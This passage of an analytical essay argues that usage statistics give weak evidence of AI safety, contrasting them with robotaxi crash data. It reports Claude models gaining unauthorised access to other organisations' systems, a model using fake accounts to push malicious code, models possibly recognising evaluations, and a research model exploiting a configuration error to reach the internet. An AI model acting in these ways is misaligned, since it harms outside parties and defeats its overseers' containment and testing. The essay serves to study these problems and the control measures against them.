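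Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 removed part of that handicap. On very hard cases from the same journal, the system was right 83% of the time, while generalist physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the scores were 80% and 47%. The system reached this level without a fleet of microphones collecting data in consulting rooms, though its underlying models may have trained on medical text.

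However, the cases were simulations built from written records. Somebody had already examined the patient and decided which findings to record, and each case had a settled diagnosis to check the answer against. A real patient may describe a pain badly or leave out the important symptom. Recorded consultations might still be the best source of data for learning to handle this, but the study provides no evidence either way.

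### Why safe use is hard to count

Waymo's strongest evidence of safety is a comparison between the number of crashes its cars had over 271 million miles and the number for human drivers. Developers of general-purpose AI have far more usage data, but turning it into the same kind of evidence is much harder.

One obstacle is that nobody has agreed what to count. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four occasions on which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Each happened during a cybersecurity test that a faulty set-up had connected to the open internet. The company's first search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents, or one per 47,000 transcripts. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same three and one more, or one per 120 million. The second rate is about 2,500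 times lower, mainly because Anthropic added transcripts in which such an incident was unlikely or impossible.

The UK's AI Security Institute later ran a test with internet access deliberately switched on and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), its model Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Crash rates also differ between a quiet suburb and a city centre, but not by a factor of millions.

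Incidents are also harder to notice than crashes. Anthropic's first search missed a set of transcripts. In its wider search, an initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, far too many for people to read, so the company had Claude review them. If the reviewer and the model under review shared a weakness, both could fail to notice an incident.

There is also no human rate to compare with. Police reports and mileage estimates show how often people crash, but no agency records how often human security testers attack a stranger's computer when given the same faulty instructions. A human benchmark would hardly help with the worst outcomes. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* gives OpenAI's definition of systemic risk as a foreseeable chance of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. Under RAND's formula, showing with 95% confidence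 that a model causes fewer than one such incident every ten years would require 30 years without one, but developers replace their models within months.

The formula also treats each mile as a separate trial. Conversations with copies of one model are not separate in that sense, because a flaw in the model or its safeguards is present in all of them. If ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of any two conversations, n conversations are worth only

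n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ at just 0.001, a million conversations are worth about 1,000, and no further number of them can be worth more. Safeguards fail in the same way. Anthropic runs filters that are meant to stop its models helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that one gap in these filters lasted eleven months. If nobody in those chats wanted a weapon, 133 million harmless conversations provide no evidence about what would have happened if somebody had.

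Deliberate misuse also weakens the evidence. Few road users try to make a robotaxi crash, so past traffic is a fair guide to future traffic. But an attacker searches for the one request in a billion that gets past a safeguard, then repeats it. The failure rate among ordinary users is almost useless for predicting how long that search will take.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it detects a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models misbehaved much less than Mythos 5 in the institute's experiments, but that the institute could not rule out that they had recognised the evaluation. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI risk, points out that published scores may be good simply because training taught models to do well on the tests. Longer testing doesn't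 solve either problem, because it produces more of the same suspect evidence.

### Safety cases for AI models

Developers have therefore started to borrow the safety case, as robotaxi companies did. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". It concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models develop new behaviour as they become more capable.

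Two months later, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's working version. Models and their safeguards must pass a safety review before moving from research to staff use, and again before release. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*, research models train without live internet access, and OpenAI tests the barriers by having teams of models try to escape. Work pauses automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

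Most of this evidence concerns containment, which people can test directly, rather than how often a model would misbehave if it had the chance. OpenAI doesn't describe its barriers as unbreakable. In September a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for eleven days. The monitoring worked, but the barrier had failed, and counting the earlier days without an escape would not have revealed the error.

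Anthropic relies more on arguments about the models themselves. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) as low, up from "very low" in February. One of the report's supporting claims is that experience with earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current ones. Waymo similarly adds up miles across software releases. Both approaches assume that earlier versions are a good guide to the current one, but this assumption is weaker for Anthropic's models because, as the report acknowledges, capabilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

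Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

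Arguing that an AI system is safe because its abilities are limited is like arguing that a car is safe because it can't exceed walking pace. The argument may be good, but it stops holding when engineers raise the speed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. At that pace, an assessment from August may be out of date by winter.

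In a June progress report, METR (2026) argued for assessing a whole company at regular intervals instead of one model on the day of its release. These assessments would also cover models that a company uses internally and never sells. The approach depends on how much of the evidence outsiders can see. For the November assessment, Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers progress faster.
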